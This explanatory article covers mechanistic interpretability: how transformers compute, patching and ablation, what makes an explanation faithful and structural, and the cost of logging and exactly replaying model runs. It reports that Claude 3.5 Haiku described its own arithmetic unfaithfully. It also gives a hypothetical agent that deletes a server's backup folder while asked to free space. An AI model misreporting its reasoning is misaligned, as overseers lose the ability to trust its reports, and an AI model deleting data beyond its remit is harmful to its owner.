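# Faithful, structural explanations of an AI system's decisions on demand

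## What happens inside a language model when it reaches a decision?

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce more text, one fragment at a time. Some of that text amounts to a decision, such as refusing a loan, changing a line of code, or answering yes or no. Someone who asks how the system reached a particular decision may want an account of the computation itself, showing the internal quantities that led to the decision and how each produced the next. A plausible reason does not meet that request, because it may have nothing to do with what the program computed.

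An engineer asks for an explanation when a model has broken something, in order to find the fault and repair it. An auditor worries that a model passed its tests for the wrong reasons. Someone affected by the decision, such as an applicant a bank turned down, wants to contest it, and in some places has a legal right to some kind of explanation.

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to supply such accounts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of how a model computes its output rather than what the output is.

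### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A short prompt is enough to show how one works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about ten of them here. Each token has its own fixed list of numbers, and this list becomes the starting value of the residual stream: a vector at each token position that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the length of this vector at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. If $h_{\ell-1}$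 is the stream before layer $\ell$, then after it the stream is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since layers only ever add, the final stream is the starting vector plus everything that any layer wrote along the way.

The attention part consists of heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a "query" vector from the stream there, and a "key" vector from the stream at that position and at every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to mix information from those positions into one vector, which it adds to the stream. Suppose that at the last token, "is", a head's scores are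 2 for "Dallas" and 0 for "capital". Ignoring the other positions, the weights are $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 0.88$ and 0.12, so most of what the head adds at "is" comes from "Dallas".

The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the stream. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies its fixed output vector by the resulting number and adds the scaled vector to the stream.

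GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers of this kind. At the first layer, the stream at each position encodes little more than which token is there, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. "Austin" gets the highest probability. A single run from the text so far to the scores for the next token is called a forward pass.

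During that pass, the network has to retrieve a fact. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced this retrieval in simple prompts that name a subject and a relation, by intervening on the attention between chosen positions. Early MLPs write many attributes of the subject into the residual stream at the subject's last token. Information about the relation (such as "capital of") moves to the final position, and attention heads then retrieve the matching attribute. The real process is probably less orderly than these three steps suggest, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues.

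A forward pass yields a single token. To get a longer answer, software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, hundreds of times for a few paragraphs. The same loop produces any reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A decision can therefore happen in one pass, as with a bare yes or no, or build up over many, and an earlier pass may determine a word that a later pass outputs. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write rhyming couplets, they found representations of candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They saw this in about half of the poems they examined.

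### Numbers without labels

Anyone who has the weights, the numbers fixed by training, can print every quantity in this process and rerun it at will. The arithmetic is simple, but the printout doesn't show what the numbers stand for, because nobody attaches a meaning to any weight during training. Developers write the layout of the network and the training procedure, which starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in some text. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez and colleagues put it. Lindsey and colleagues compare trained models to living organisms, whose intricate mechanisms evolved through a simple process. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of one of the main research groups in the field, states of large language models that "nobody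 really knows how they work internally".

An ordinary lending program contains a variable called "income" because a programmer put it there, but researchers had to run experiments to discover one thing that neuron 2760 of layer 28 does in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this neuron raises the score of "John", both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

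An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces during a forward pass, such as a neuron's output or the stream at one position. A *feature* is a unit or a direction in the activations that stands for something a person can name. Published examples include the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and being in a test. To see how a direction works, suppose the stream has only two numbers and the direction for "Texas" is (0.6, 0.8). If the stream is (3, 4), its dot product with that direction is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so Texas is strongly present, and if the stream is (4, −3), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so Texas is absent. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature change the model's behaviour accordingly, which rules out patterns that merely correlate with a concept.

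A neuron often responds to several things that look unrelated, rather than to a single feature. The usual explanation has been *superposition*: the network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this effect by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap.

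The scheme is useful only if features are rarely present together. For example, five features can be represented by arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is present, the reading along its own arrow is 1, and the reading along either neighbour is 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, they partly cancel, and the same steps give zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent.

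Whether large language models work like this is in dispute. Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis, partly because neurons can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons to go round. The case against superposition in MLP neurons grew a good deal stronger in the autumn of 2026:

- In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.
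- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a related model on each pass, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.
- Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what sets them off, and found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

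Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described with about as few neurons as features, which researchers extract with a separately trained network.

Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the residual stream as the stream has numbers to hold their output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, therefore expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons, which would fit most of these results.

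Even if neurons were readable, there would still be a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

Any one task may involve far fewer. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out a task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the two together raises the score of "Prize". Lindsey and colleagues found a real circuit for the Dallas prompt, in which features for Dallas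 activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". They also found a shortcut that did not depend on the Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Two experiments on a toy network

Swapping Texas for California is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation during a run and observes the effect on the output. The two basic interventions are *ablation*, which removes or neutralises a part of the network, and *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one run into another. An example with three units can illustrate both.

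In this toy model, unit T is 1 if the prompt mentions Dallas and 0 if it mentions Oakland. Unit K is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. A third unit, N = max(0, T + K − 1), is 1 only when T and K are both 1. The model has only two words to choose from. "Austin" scores 4N, and "Sacramento" always scores 2.

| Run | T | K | N | Score of "Austin" | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
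| Dallas prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 88% |
| Oakland prompt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Dallas prompt, T at zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Dallas prompt, K at zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Dallas prompt, T at its average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| Oakland prompt, T from the Dallas run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 88% |
| Oakland prompt, K from the Dallas run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% |

Ablation identifies both T and K, since removing either one breaks the answer, but it doesn't show that T tracks the city and K tracks the question. The result also depends on the replacement value. Using zero flips the answer, while using the average over the two prompts makes either answer equally likely. Heimersheim and Nanda mildly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

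Patching can distinguish the two units because the Dallas and Oakland prompts differ only in the city. Copying T from the Dallas run into the Oakland run changes the answer to "Austin", while copying K has no effect because K was 1 in both runs. In a real model, the experimenter runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with one component overwritten by its saved value. The experimenter records how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris" and repeats this for every component of interest. If the saved activations came from an Italian translation of the prompt, the same procedure would find where the model represents the prompt's language. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, also includes path patching, a finer version that changes only what one chosen component passes to another.

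The direction of copying affects which units an experiment finds. Suppose a third prompt mentions Oakland but doesn't ask for a capital, so that T, K and N are all 0. Copying T alone from the Dallas run into this one leaves N at max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, as does copying K alone. Of the three units, only N restores "Austin" when copied by itself. In the opposite direction, copying a zero from the third prompt into any one of the three units breaks the Dallas answer. An experimenter who copied only into the failing run would therefore miss T and K, because that direction tests which units suffice to restore a behaviour, whereas copying into the working run tests which units the behaviour needs.

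Ablation can also understate a component's role when the network has a backup for it. Suppose the toy model has a backup unit that is inactive while T is active and supplies 0.7 in its place when an experimenter ablates T. The ablation then leaves N at 0.7 and "Austin" at a score of 2.8, which is still a probability of 69%. T looks like a minor contributor, although it produced the whole effect of the city in the original run. Attention heads in real language models behave this way too, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect.

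They also stress that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompts used. Patching between prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum, for example, will not reveal components that treat the two alike, including any that encode that the answer must be a place. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models reading program code, repeats their warning that the method gives evidence of a causal contribution under a particular set-up but does not fully explain the algorithm.

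## What makes an explanation structural rather than a summary?

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answered 95. They then asked how it got the answer, and the model described the method children learn at school. According to its reply, it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers had also traced the computation, using a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, and the trace didn't match that description. The network estimates the size of the sum on one path and works out its last digit on another. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The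 researchers also traced the conversation in which they had asked about the method, and found the same features behind the answer.

Many explanation tools only score each piece of the input by its influence on the output. For this prompt, "36" and "59" would presumably score highest. A reader can predict from these scores that changing 59 will change the answer, but not what the new answer will be.

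The carrying account and the traced account both lead to the right answer for any sum, so telling them apart requires an intervention. An experimenter could replace the feature for 6 + 9 with the feature for another pair of last digits and leave everything else unchanged.

| Account | Expected answer, no change | 6 + 9 replaced by 9 + 9 | 6 + 9 replaced by 1 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the one | 95 | 98 | 83 |
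| Size path and last-digit path | 95 | 98 | 93 |
| List of influential tokens | no prediction | no prediction | no prediction |

Since 1 + 2 produces no carry, the school method gives 8 tens and 3 ones, or 83. In the traced account, the replacement does not affect the size path, so the answer stays in the nineties and only its last digit changes, giving 93.

Lindsey and colleagues did make the 9 + 9 replacement, in a journal citation where the model had to work out the year of volume 36. Its answer changed from 1995 to 1998. This shows the model uses the same feature well outside plain sums, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 carries a one too. Separate experiments by the same team give better evidence against carrying, because the size path stayed mostly intact when they suppressed the last-digit features.

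A *structural explanation* identifies the internal variables that led to a decision, locates each one in the model, and shows how each produced the next. A *summary explanation* identifies what mattered, or explains why the answer is reasonable, without showing how the model computed it. Either kind is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* if it convinces a human reader. The list of influential tokens is a faithful summary. The carrying account is plausible and looks structural because it has intermediate values and steps, but it is unfaithful.

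### Criteria for an account of the mechanism

Researchers don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes in a footnote. Two proposals from 2025 supply most of what such a definition would need.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements for an explanation. One is that it must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the rule that picks a token from the probabilities. They accept that this limits such explanations when much of the behaviour comes from the surrounding system. For example, when a decision builds up over hundreds of forward passes, a full account also has to include which tokens the software picked.

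The explanation must also be ontic, meaning that the things it names have to exist. They give the example of someone who explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each step causes the next, but the explanation fails because there is no aether. To decide whether a pattern of activations represents a property, they borrow three tests from Jacqueline Harding. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and an experimenter must be able to make the model get the property wrong by patching the pattern. The Texas features in the Dallas prompt pass the last test, as swapping them for California features showed.

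An explanation must be causal-mechanistic, which rules out correlations, purposes and general laws. For example, "metals expand when heated" is a general law that covers a lengthening rod, but the mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the explanation to include every step from cause to effect. Finally, it must be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong. The expected answer of 93 in the table is a prediction that an experiment could test.

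They also define two kinds of faithfulness. Let $x_i$ be the model's activations at layer $i$, and $s_i$ the activations that the explanation implies for that layer. The explanation has *explanatory faithfulness*, over a chosen set of inputs, to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i.$$

An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it yields the same outputs as the model. As long as the model adds correctly, the school method of addition is behaviourally faithful on every sum, so comparing right answers can't show that the model uses a different method. Mistakes are more informative. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that careful studies of edge cases and breakdowns can reveal the signature of a particular algorithm, and that the field has neglected them.

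Neuroscientists use a similar standard. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) discusses an artificial network that serves as a model of the primate visual system. The case for it rests on its ability to recognise objects, and also on researchers' ability to map the activity in its different layers onto recordings from successive stages of the visual pathway.

The definition is harder to apply to an explanation in words, because "the sum is near 92" doesn't specify any activations. Someone has to work out which activations it implies and how close a match must be.

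In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) ask how much of a model an explanation covers. They treat the model as a graph of operations and annotate parts of it. Each annotation consists of a claim about what a part does and evidence for that claim. An explanation has *structural coverage* when its annotations cover every node. It has *compositional coverage* when it also explains every place where the results of different parts combine.

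In their example, one part of a medical model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts perfectly still doesn't know whether the model adds the factors, multiplies them or does something more complicated. If both factors are 2 for a patient, the total is 4 whether the model adds or multiplies, so that result doesn't show which it does. If a drug then lowers the blood pressure factor to 1, adding gives 3 and multiplying gives 2. A patient deciding whether to take the drug would want to know which the model does. Similarly, an account of 36 + 59 that described both paths, but not how their results combine into 95, would lack compositional coverage.

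Merry and colleagues apply this standard to whole models, over all inputs, and meet it for PREDICT, a heart-risk model with twelve predictors. They argue that densely connected neural networks mostly fail it, because even a tiny one with 37 nodes and 336 connections has about $10^{101}$ possible subgraphs, too many to search for the meaningful ones. But this rules out only exhaustive search, and Lindsey and colleagues found the Dallas circuit in a vastly larger network without searching exhaustively. Merry and colleagues also present their test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. An explanation of a single decision would only need to cover the parts of the model that contributed to that decision.

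### Marr's three levels

A scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 helps to place both proposals. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies it to AI. The *computational* level is the problem that a system solves. For a cash register this is arithmetic, which is why the order of the items doesn't affect the total. The *algorithmic* level is the representations and steps the system uses to solve the problem, and the *implementation* level is how a physical system carries those out.

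For 36 + 59, the computational level is addition. The school method and the two-path method are different algorithms for it, and the implementation is the weights and neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A structural explanation describes a system at the algorithmic level, but it must also identify where the system implements each variable it names. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class explanatory faithfulness as an algorithmic property and add that an explanation's stages must be "locatable" in the model's layers. Merry and colleagues distinguish structural coverage, which ties an explanation to the implementation, from compositional coverage, which ensures that it contains an algorithm and not only the algorithm's components.

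The two groups who use Marr's scheme define its implementation level differently. Ku and colleagues include circuits and activation patching, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi include only matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them. The difference matters little for explaining a decision, because the explanation must include both the algorithm and its location.

### What an account may leave out

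The demand that an explanation match the activations at every layer shouldn't be taken literally, because the best explanation of a network would then be a copy of it. In the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that good explanations compress what they explain by using its regularities. They admit elsewhere that compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it.

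Merry and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a number and adds up the results. One could list what each input contributes and say that the model adds the contributions together, but most people would learn nothing from this complete account. A useful explanation would sort the inputs into groups, such as demographics, lab values and medications, and describe how the groups combine, though 10,000 arbitrary inputs may not fall into sensible groups.

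How much detail an explanation should keep depends on its purpose. Providing guarantees about a safety-critical system requires more precision than steering a chatbot away from a topic. Williams and colleagues make the same point about mechanisms in biology, where some scientists study organs and others study ion channels, and neither level is the real one. Whether a decision has a single correct explanation is a separate dispute.

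The criteria above suggest that an explanation can leave out a detail as long as including it would not change what the reader expects to happen under the interventions that matter to them. Lindsey and colleagues leave most of the active features out of their diagrams and merge similar ones by hand, which does little harm to a reader who only wants to know where the 5 in 95 came from.

A structural explanation has to keep the variables that the answer depended on and any second route to the same answer. An account of the Dallas prompt that included only the route through Texas would lead a reader to overestimate the effect of suppressing the Texas features, because the network also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The explanation also has to keep the place where the routes join, as the blood pressure example shows. It should also indicate roughly how much it leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues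 do this with "error nodes", which represent whatever their readable stand-in for the network could not reproduce.

Explanation is harder if the network relies on concepts that no person has a name for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts" and leave open how common they are. Researchers could still locate a variable that represents such a concept and measure its effects, but they could not tell the reader what it stands for.

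An explanation can meet all of these criteria even if the model's reasons are bad. Merry and colleagues stress that an explanation can be fully valid for a model that is wrong about the world. For example, if a bank's model refuses applicants because of the font on the form, a faithful explanation will include the font.

### Five borderline cases

A saliency map colours the parts of an input by how much they influenced the output. It is a summary for the reason Merry and colleagues give: it identifies which inputs the model used but not how it used them. It can mislead even as a summary. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied scoring methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Complete" means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on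 some baseline input. "Linear" means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. They proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

For example, suppose a lending model uses only income, the baseline is an income of zero, and an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 10 points more than the baseline. Completeness then requires the method to credit income with +10, regardless of whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues note that running the model again with changed inputs can work better once the user knows exactly what they want to find out.

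A counterfactual is the result of rerunning a model with a changed input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this, and it may be exactly true. It is still a summary, because many mechanisms would fit it. One model might compare income with a fixed threshold, another might divide the size of the loan by income, and another might use income to guess the applicant's age. Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts, not the model's internal logic.

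A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A tree fitted to a model's outputs can imitate the model closely and is easy to inspect, but its steps don't show how the model reaches those outputs. Similarly, a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would match a perfect adder on every one of them but contain nothing about how the adder works. The philosopher Carl Craver calls such models *phenomenal* rather than explanatory, because they describe and predict without giving a mechanism. A fitted tree is also least reliable on inputs unlike those used to fit it, which may be the ones an auditor worries about.

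A full dump of the weights omits nothing about the network, but it contains no named variables, and without the prompt it isn't about a particular decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider adding a trace of the whole run, which is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. They regard it as a trivial explanation and usually a bad one.

The hardest case is a list of the concepts active inside the model, because it meets part of the definition. Each concept is an internal variable with a name and a location, but the list leaves out the algorithm. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical prompts, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes, and the model has to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chooses visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy,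 were active although the prompt never mentions the condition, and so were features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. A list would include both diagnoses without showing which of them led to the question.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked instead about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile-duct disorders.

Even a variable that contributed to an answer could have played several different roles. When the model works out (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering "9". Because a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use 9 as a step on the way to 27. A list of contributing variables would include "9" whether it was the answer or an intermediate result. Researchers seem to be turning to this problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write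 that attention is shifting from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support a mechanistic explanation.

### When a summary is enough

Many people who ask for an explanation don't need to know how the system works internally. Wachter and colleagues list three things a person affected by a decision may want: to understand why it was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a different result. They argue that none of these requires explaining the internal logic, which may involve millions of connected variables that a layperson couldn't use.

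They are clearly right about the last aim. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough knows what to do next, and a diagram of features would add nothing. Contesting a decision is less clear-cut. If the applicant suspects that postcode counted against them, someone can resubmit the application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. That works when the suspicion is right. If the real cause is something nobody thought to vary, no single rerun will reveal it, but an account of the mechanism might.

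A summary can also support more predictions than a structural explanation. Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict text does better when the correct output is common, and "30" is more common in text than "29". This explanation describes no circuit or internal variable, but it also fits a quite different task, decoding a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when it was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A trace of one letter count would not have led anyone to expect the cipher result.

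Such regularities are less help with a particular decision, or with inputs nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the space of possible inputs is so large that any account based on behaviour alone must either leave out large regions or describe them only roughly. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know which step went wrong, and an auditor who suspects a model passed its tests for the wrong reasons can't settle the question with more tests of the same sort.

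One person may need the summary and another the mechanism behind it. Merry and colleagues compare this to medicine. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, and a pharmacologist can check the trials and measurements that support the claim. A structural explanation could support a short summary of an AI system's decision in the same way. When a system adds two numbers, "it estimated the size of the sum and looked up the last digit" is about as easy to follow as "it carried the one", but a reader can't tell from the sentences alone which is true.

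## Why is a complete log of the computation not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can use tools such as a file system or a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes a folder of backups. The program around the model usually keeps a log, which might contain these lines:

| Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
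| 14:02:11 | Request | Free up 200 GB on this server |
| 14:02:15 | Tool call | List folders by size; the largest is "snapshots" |
| 14:02:19 | Tool call | Open the notes file in "snapshots"; 300 words returned |
| 14:02:26 | Tool call | Delete "snapshots"; succeeded |

Such logs often also record the model's name, its settings and any approval that a person gave. They are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but they show only the inputs and outputs of the model's computation. The owner can see that the agent opened the notes before it deleted the folder, but not whether anything in the notes affected the deletion. The log would have the same four lines whether the model represented the folder as junk or represented it as backups and deleted it anyway. Some logs include reasoning that the model wrote before acting, but that reasoning is also an output, and it could be as wrong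 as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one.

The owner might therefore also want a log of everything that happens inside the model. That raises three problems: keeping the log, reproducing a run that nobody recorded, and turning the numbers into reasons. Engineers can now deal with the first two, with some tradeoffs, but the third is much harder.

### The size of the record

Meta's open model Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and 28,672 neurons in each MLP. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the stream after every layer takes

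$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ million bytes}$$

for each token, and the MLP activations take

$$80 \times 28{,}672 \times 2 \approx 4.6 \text{ million bytes.}$$

Together these take up 5.9 MB per token, or about 59 GB for a session of 10,000 tokens. The attention weights would add roughly 512 GB, because for each token, each of the 64 heads in every layer computes a weight for every earlier position.

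Anyone can store 59 GB to study one puzzling decision, but a provider can't store that much for every customer. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calls storing all activations infeasible and cites a figure of about two trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. If all those models were the size of Llama-2-70B, the stream and MLP activations alone would fill 12 million terabytes a day.

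Storing the activations is also unnecessary, because the weights and the tokens determine them, up to rounding. At four bytes each, 10,000 tokens take up 40 KB, about 1.5 million times less than the 59 GB of activations. The weights take up another 140 GB, but one copy is enough for every decision that version of the model makes. The provider can recompute the activations for the few decisions that someone asks about.

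This only works if the provider keeps the exact tokens that entered the model, including those no user typed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Llama 3.2's standard template inserts the current date into the prompt, and when their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to produce different outputs on different processors. For an agent, the provider also has to keep what each tool returned, because the deleted folder can't be listed again.

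Recomputation also requires the model's weights. If a company retires a model and deletes its weights, nobody can recompute anything, even if the customer kept careful transcripts. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider for recomputation even while the model is in service.

### Why a rerun can give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

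$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

In the first line, adding each 4 has no effect, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000. In the second line, the two 4s are added first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. Real processors keep more digits, but a single MLP neuron in Llama-2-70B adds up 8,192 products, so the order of addition can still affect the result.

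Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an essay from an AI company, traced the variation mainly to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. With a batch of one, the software may split the sum of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ between two cores and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With a batch of four, each core has enough work to handle whole sums, so it adds the same four numbers from left to right (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *CoRun*, 2026). The numbers inside one person's run therefore depend on how busy the service was. What the other customers wrote made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments.

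Other people's text can affect the computation in some mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that an expert may have limited capacity, so the other requests in the batch can affect which experts a token reaches. A rerun might then use different weights, a bigger change than a rounding error. Still, when Cankaya repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models under fixed conditions, all but one gave identical results. The exception used a compressed number format whose code added numbers in whatever order the cores finished.

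Tiny rounding errors can change the output when two candidate tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

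Once one token differs, the rest of the text usually differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same requests with and without other traffic on the server. The two answers commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions. Changing the type or number of processors can have the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in early tokens grow into different chains of thought. Cooper and colleagues cite its finding that accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 set-ups.

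For most explanations, this matters less than it might seem. An investigator can feed the recorded tokens back into the model so that the rerun follows the same text. The activations will then usually differ only by rounding, which won't remove a strong Texas feature. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of the tokens the model would pick in such a rerun match the recorded ones, provided both runs use the same random numbers.

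Near-ties are the exception. A full explanation of why one of those eight answers said "New York City" would have to include the rounding, and therefore how many other people were using the server at that moment.

### The price of an exact rerun

Cooper and colleagues say that audits in finance, healthcare and law require replaying a model's exact response. The direct way to do this is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 of the model's answers about Feynman were identical.

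Such "batch-invariant" software is slower because it can't always divide up a batch in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines' test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and improving the attention code cut that to 42. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss in tokens per second in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

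Work in 2026 has brought the price down:

- Gond and colleagues generate tokens the fast way, recheck them in groups of a fixed size and discard any that fail. Only requests that need an exact rerun go through the check, and more than half of those pass without losing a token. *MarginGate* (2026) saves more by rechecking only when the choice of token was close.
- Zhao and colleagues fill up every batch with dummy entries to a fixed size while the model generates text, and process each prompt on its own. This gave 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant software, though it wastes work on a quiet server. It guarantees nothing if the hardware or the software version changes.
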